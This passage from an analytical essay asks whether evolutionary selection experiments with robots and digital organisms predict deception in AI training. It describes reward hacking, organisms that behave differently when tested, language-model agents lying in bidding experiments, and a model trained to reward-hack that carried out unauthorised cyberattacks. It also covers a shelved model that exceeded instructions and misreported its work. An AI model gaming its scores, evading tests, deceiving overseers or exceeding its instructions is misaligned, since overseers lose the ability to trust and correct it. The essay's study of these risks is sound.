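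A robot's score also did not depend on how it treated robots from other groups, because it never met any. Human moralities, by contrast, generally include some duties to strangers. If taking food from another group had earned points, the same process that favoured sharing would have favoured raiding.

The same procedure also rewarded misleading others. When groupmates were unrelated and selection acted on individuals, robots that hid the food's location left more descendants. Selection favoured any behaviour that raised the relevant score, whether honest or misleading.

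Defenders of the bottom-up approach can reply that designers choose the groups and the scoring, so they do not have to breed robots in conditions that reward hiding. Designers can use clones and select whole groups, as Floreano and Keller did with their aircraft. They do not even need genetic clones. According to *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots*, kinship can also play a role in learning and culture, and robots that learn from one another may give up some of their own chances of survival to help those they share information with.

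This is a good answer for an engineer who knows what the robots should do, but a weaker defence of evolving morality, because the designer has already decided who counts as a member of the group and whose gains matter. The scoring formula already contains much of the ethical theory that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Wallach and Allen's term "operational morality" fits the robots well, since they use it for machines whose moral significance lies entirely with the people who design and use them.

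Designers still save some work, because they can specify an outcome without knowing which behaviour will produce it. Clones evolved to light up at the food without anyone specifying that behaviour, but designers couldn't guarantee it. Eight of the 20 clone populations under group-level selection instead evolved to light up at the poison as a warning, which was less useful.

A more ambitious reply is that human beings evolved by the same amoral process, which produced liars as well as saints, and still developed moralities. The robots lacked much of what may have made this possible. They could not recognise one another, remember a favour, build a reputation or criticise a cheat. Their failure to help strangers is therefore weak evidence against richer versions of the bottom-up approach. Their success in helping clones is also weak evidence for the approach, because a controller that gives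 every groupmate the same share, regardless of its identity or past behaviour, has none of these abilities.

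## What evolved robots can tell us about training AI

The Lausanne experiments can also be used to make a more worrying argument than the one for evolving moral machines. Some of the robots came to hide where the food was, so AI systems that learn from scores might come to hide things from the people who train them. The argument assumes that training selects on measured behaviour, that selection removes or distorts honest information wherever it lowers the score, and that honest information sometimes does lower the score in AI training.

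Most of these AI systems are large language models, which learn to predict text from huge collections of human writing. Developers then fine-tune them, or adjust them for particular uses, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces many responses, a program or a human rater scores them, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This procedure doesn't involve selecting parents or mutating genomes, so the robots are relevant only if it has similar effects to evolution.

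### What a score selects

Selection keeps whatever raises the score, including behaviour that defeats the designer's purpose. Lehman and colleagues give several examples from GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty computer programs and keeps the versions that pass the most tests. One task was to repair a program that sorted lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the output was in order, and GenProg evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted. In another experiment, programs scored higher the closer their output came to a correct answer stored in a file. One program deleted the file, and the scoring code then gave every program perfect marks.

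AI researchers use the term reward hacking for earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. It can result from subtler flaws than a file that programs can delete. In an experiment on learning, simulated agents had to find out which objects were food and which were poison. The experimenters always alternated food and poison, and the best networks that evolved ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating.

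Reinforcement learning pushes behaviour in the same direction as breeding does, at least in a simple case. Suppose that a fraction p of answers flatter the rater and score F, while the rest are frank and score H. If the answers come from a population in which each individual always gives one kind, and parents reproduce in proportion to their scores, the fraction of flatterers changes in one generation by

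Δp = p(1 − p)(F − H) / w̄

where w̄ is the average score. Now suppose that the answers come from a single model that flatters with probability p. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning adjusts the number θ that sets this probability, through p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), by an average of

Δθ = α·p(1 − p)(F − H)

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the steps. Both formulas contain p(1 − p), the variance in behaviour, which also determined how fast food sharing could spread among the robots.

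Suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers are flattering, and flattering answers score 0.7 while honest ones score 0.5. One generation of breeding raises the share of flattering answers to 13.5 per cent, and one step of reinforcement learning with a learning rate of 1 raises it to 10.2 per cent. Either method can increase flattery without any motive to flatter, but only if some answers are already flattering.

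Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning does select on measured behaviour, but it is only part of how a language model is trained. In the earlier and much larger part, the model learns to predict the next piece of a human text, and nobody scores what it does with that ability.

### When honesty lowers the score

The robots show that selection can suppress information even when the penalty for giving it away is small. A robot that lit up at the food lost at most a little feeding time, yet the robots evolved to keep their lamps mostly dark there. The evidence that selection also distorted the information is weaker.

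Whether misleading someone raises an agent's score depends on everything the scoring counts, including any penalty for being caught. Suppose that an AI agent has failed at a task. Admitting the failure scores 0.2, while falsely claiming success scores 1 if nobody checks and 0 if a check exposes the claim. If checks catch a fraction d of false claims, lying scores 1 − d on average, so selection favours it if checks catch less than 80 per cent. If the developers raise the score for an honest admission to 0.5, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. The Lausanne scoring counted only time on the food and the poison, so nothing in it could make up for the points a robot lost by being honest.

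Some AI training contains such conflicts. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) points out that human raters reward what they think is true. Suppose a rater has false beliefs about five questions in a hundred and marks the rest correctly. If a model knows every answer and always answers truthfully, it scores 95. If it also predicts the rater's mistakes and repeats them, it scores 100. A model that knows less than the rater gains little from this strategy, because its best guess at the truth is usually also its best guess at what the rater believes. The conflict therefore grows as models come to know more than the people who rate them.

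Other training tasks have no such conflict. In the puzzle Countdown, the model has to build a target number from a few given ones, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A program can check whether an answer like 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 is right, so the model cannot score by repeating anyone's false belief.

### Organisms that stopped replicating when tested

A developer who penalises whatever a test reveals may also favour behaviour that the test does not reveal. This happened to the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria, whose account Lehman and colleagues include in their collection. His organisms were small computer programs rather than robots. They copied themselves, with occasional mutations, and competed with one another. Those that performed certain tasks ran their code faster and so replicated faster.

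Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand harmful mutations, without the added effect of faster replication. The system therefore paused at every mutation, put the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated. If the mutant replicated faster than its parent, the system eliminated it.

Replication rates stayed constant at first and then began to rise. Ofria eventually found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs and to replicate quickly everywhere else.

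Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept improving, because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

A hypothetical example shows why that gamble succeeds on average. Suppose an ordinary organism's descendants double once per unit of time, and performing the task makes them double twice. A mutant that performs the task half the time has descendants that double 1.5 times per unit on average. After ten units, the ordinary organism has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants. The mutant has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 if it passed the test and none if it failed, an average of 16,384. The mutant faces the test only once, but its advantage compounds for as long as its descendants carry no new mutations.

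Ofria finally succeeded by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and eliminating any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors in the normal environment. He no longer relied on a separate test to predict how an organism would behave elsewhere.

This case is closer to AI training than the lamp experiments are, because the organisms misled the experimenter. They had no representation of Ofria or of a test, but a difference in the inputs was enough for selection to act on. Lehman and colleagues give no figures for how many organisms evolved the habit or how long it took, so the case shows only that this can happen. The filter was also very strict, eliminating every mutant that showed an improvement.

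### Breeding many controllers or adjusting one model

The robots evolved in a population whose members competed for parenthood. Reinforcement learning usually adjusts a single model. Evolution strategies, which outdid a gradient method at learning to choose rare cooperative partners, lie between the two. They start from one model, make N copies and add small random changes to every weight of each copy. They score the copies and then move the original's weights towards the changes that scored well:

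new weights = old weights + α · (1/N) · Σ Zₙεₙ

Here εₙ is the random change in copy n, and Zₙ is that copy's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose that a weight is 0.50 and that its values in three copies are 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, so ε is +1, 0 and −1 on the method's scale. If the copies score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the values of Z are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The average of Zε is 0.82, and with α = 0.01 the weight rises to 0.508. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), which compares models trained by evolution strategies and by reinforcement learning, describes the method as an approximation to a gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest.

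No copy becomes a parent in this procedure, because the next round starts from one updated model. The copies also usually don't meet. This removes the kind of conflict that led the robots to darken their lamps, in which a robot did better if its groupmates went elsewhere. A copy working alone cannot gain by misleading another copy, but it can still gain from behavior the designers don't want if the score rewards it.

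Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used the method to fine-tune seven language models with up to eight billion weights. Accuracy on the Countdown puzzle rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 to 21.4 points for the reinforcement learning methods. They used a population of 30, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more on much smaller models.

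In a second task, Qiu and colleagues tested how each method dealt with a flawed score. They rewarded a model for answers close in length to the shortest correct answer, without checking whether the answers were correct. Reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsensical symbols, but a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour prevented this. Evolution strategies reached similar scores without such a penalty and never produced this kind of nonsense.

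Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, reinforcement learning tries out variations at every step of an answer, so it has many chances to find a trick. Second, evolution strategies reward weights that still do well when changed slightly, and a trick that needs exactly the right weights fails after such changes. They acknowledge that they lack direct evidence for the mechanism, and the comparison covers one task, one model and four runs per setting.

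An older result shows that evolution strategies can also exploit flaws. According to Lehman and colleagues, a team at the University of Freiburg used them to train an agent for the Atari game Q*bert. The agent found a sequence of moves that finished the first level without starting the next one, and points then kept accumulating. This raised the best known score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Averaging over neighbouring weights protects only against tricks that a small change in the weights would break.

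### Starting from human text

The robots began with random weights, but language models begin with what they have learned from human writing, which includes lies, sales talk and bluffing. Selection does not need to build up such strategies from random changes, because a model can already use them.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, wrote 50 scenarios in which two language-model agents bid against each other for a client's contract. Each agent had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. Another model played the client and chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. A language-model auditor compared those statements with the private profiles. After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

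The researchers did this with six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The table gives the averages across all six when the instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 88% | 94% |
| Turns that contained a falsehood | 48% | 63% |

When the agents in Ying and colleagues' experiment revised their instructions in order to win, they won more often and a larger share of what they said was false. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that rare alternatives cannot displace it once it is common, but their experiment does not test this. Each agent rewrote its instructions once, its weights did not change, and there was no population in which a rare honest agent could have spread or died out. The experiment also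 does not show deception emerging, since falsehoods already appeared in most sessions before the agents revised their instructions.

The comparison with honest agents is also unclear. In one version, the researchers steered the agents towards honesty when they reviewed a session, and the Gemini agent then won every bid. But the auditor counted 5.3 to 5.4 false claims per session from the Gemini and Kimi agents under this guidance, compared with about 3.7 from agents without it. Because the agents steered towards honesty made more false claims, their results cannot show how well honest agents do.

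The set-up resembles the Lausanne treatment in which misleading lights evolved. Each agent gained at the other's expense, and liars faced no later punishment. A client who checked past work or remembered broken promises would have changed the incentives. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that they left out long-term reputation.

The word "deception" fits the agents better than the robots, whose 33-weight controllers could neither explicitly choose to deceive nor recognise their own falsehoods. In their written reflections, the Gemini agents explicitly chose to deceive in 80 per cent of turns and the Qwen agents in 60 per cent. Without any steering towards deception, the agents also recognised all the falsehoods that the auditor had found in their statements.

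A language model's weights also affect many behaviours at once, so training on one task can change what the model does in another. *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, an Anthropic study from 2026, tested this by training a model called Hacker-Opus to hack its rewards. The researchers then put it into simulations of recent incidents in which AI agents had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. Hacker-Opus took part in all of them, and in one simulation it attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to get the answer key to its task. An earlier version of the model, from before the reward-hacking training, never made an unauthorised attack. Ordinary behavioural tests gave little sign that anything was wrong with Hacker-Opus.

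The comparison between the two versions is good evidence that the training caused the difference between them. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers set out to produce a reward hacker. They tentatively call reward hacking a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents. Nobody tested the food-hiding Lausanne robots on a second task, so there is no evidence of a similar spread from one behaviour to another in them.

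### Overseers and rivals

The robots misled rivals, whereas the argument about AI concerns a model that misleads the people who train and supervise it. Rival robots could not change the scoring, and their only defence was to evolve a weaker response to blue light over later generations. People overseeing a model can change its scoring, run it again on different inputs, inspect its weights or discard it.

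These powers make the robots a poor guide to how long misleading behaviour would last in an AI system. The followers' response to blue light declined over hundreds of generations and never quite disappeared, while Ofria could work out what had gone wrong and change the procedure until the evasion stopped. But an overseer has to notice the problem first, and Ofria could see the replication rates rising. If the data had not shown the organisms' gain, the faulty test would probably have stayed in place.

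The robots and language models also have different reasons to mislead. Room at the food patch was limited, so a robot lost feeding time to the competitors it attracted. A language model does not compete with its rater. It gains from misleading the rater only because of how the rater or a program assigns points, which developers can change directly.

### Copies of one model

Companies often run many copies of a model at the same time. The copies have the same weights, so they resemble the groups of cloned robots that evolved to signal food to one another. Whether training makes the copies cooperate depends on how it assigns credit.

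Two copies of an AI can have identical weights and still not learn to share as the cloned robots did, because the result also depends on the training method. Suppose each copy can give up 0.25 points to give the other 1 point. If training tests each change to the weights by pairing the changed AI with a copy of itself, it will favour sharing, because two sharers each earn 0.75 points more than two keepers. Evolution tested the robot clones this way. Reinforcement learning can instead reward each copy only for its own points and treat its partner as part of the environment. Sharing then loses a copy 0.25 points whatever its partner does, so training moves both copies towards keeping.

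If copies do learn to help one another, people outside the group may not benefit. Hendrycks argues that kin selection among AI systems would make them favour one another over humans, with whom they share almost no inherited information. Hendrycks states Hamilton's rule backwards, writing that the ratio of cost to benefit must be greater than relatedness, when it must be smaller. The conclusion still follows from the correct rule, because costly help cannot spread through kinship when relatedness is zero.

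The robot experiments provide no evidence about cooperation against an overseer. Groups of clones competed with each other to reproduce, but nobody in the arena supervised them, and honest signals among clones did not directly harm outsiders. Kin selection also works only when the results of helping affect who reproduces. Copies of a model with fixed weights can help one another without making helping more common, unless the developers use the results to train the next version.

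### Selection among AI products

Models also compete after training, when companies decide which ones to release, customers decide which to use, and developers copy the successful ones. Hendrycks's main argument is about this competition. As the biologist Richard Lewontin defined it, natural selection needs only three conditions. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three, because different organisations build different agents, new versions inherit designs and data from old ones, and agents that work better or are harder to switch off will spread.

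Hendrycks expects successful systems to be selfish, meaning that they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, one company might instruct its agent never to break the law, while another instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and competitors will feel pressure to follow.

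Hendrycks also considers why altruism, which evolves in nature, might not lead AI systems to help humans. Animals repay favours, but an AI system far more capable than people would gain little from their help. Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members. As remedies, he proposes better training objectives, internal safeguards that work like a conscience, and institutions that restrain competition.

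Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, yet breeders have produced meek and obedient breeds by killing or excluding aggressive dogs. Boudry and Friederich argue that the inference to selfishness holds only if selection is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses what reproduces. They consider AI closer to a domesticated species than a wild one, because humans still decide which systems to develop, approve and release, and GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild.

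Boudry and Friederich do not equate domestication with safety. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill. They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves, with variation and competition for computing power, selection could favour systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral".

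Market competition is the hard case for Boudry and Friederich, because it can produce outcomes that no company wants. They respond that aviation and nuclear power both became safer while firms and states competed, thanks to regulation, legal liability and customers' demand for safety. They admit that AI has a much wider range of uses and that even its makers understand it poorly. But they note that farmers bred crops for thousands of years without understanding genes, and that this selection was not blind, even though it sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

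The robot experiments support Boudry and Friederich on the main point. Whether the robots helped or misled one another depended on how the experimenters bred them, and the results do not suggest that selection by itself leads to selfishness.

The same experiments show that control over reproduction does not guarantee the behaviour the breeder wants. The Lausanne researchers did not set out to breed robots that hid food. Boudry and Friederich answer the objection that AI systems might deceive their breeders by arguing that an intention to deceive presupposes selfishness, and that a Darwinian version of the objection would need deception to build up over generations without the designers responding. GenProg weakens this reply. Its score decided which programs reproduced, and one program still got a perfect score by deleting the answers, with no prior selfishness or intention to deceive. Ofria's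 organisms did build up their evasion over generations, but they are a less clear case because they replicated on their own and Ofria only culled them. Neither example involves a drive for dominance, which is what Boudry and Friederich mainly dispute.

Boudry returned to the subject in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), calling Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, in computers as well as in nature. Boudry considers this worry better grounded than the argument that any intelligent system will try to preserve itself because it must exist to achieve its goals. The two sides therefore agree that blind selection would produce such creatures, but disagree about whether competition between companies will come to resemble it.

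OpenAI selected against an unwanted trait in September 2026 when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that the tests found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and fail to report accurately what it had done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

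Boudry and Friederich predicted this when they wrote that developers would try to weed out deceitful systems. The case also shows why selection in training should be treated separately from selection among products. OpenAI's training produced a model with the unwanted behaviour, and the company then decided not to release it. It is unclear from the news reports whether reward hacking caused the behaviour. A company with lower standards or less thorough tests might have released the same model, leaving customers to discover the problem themselves.
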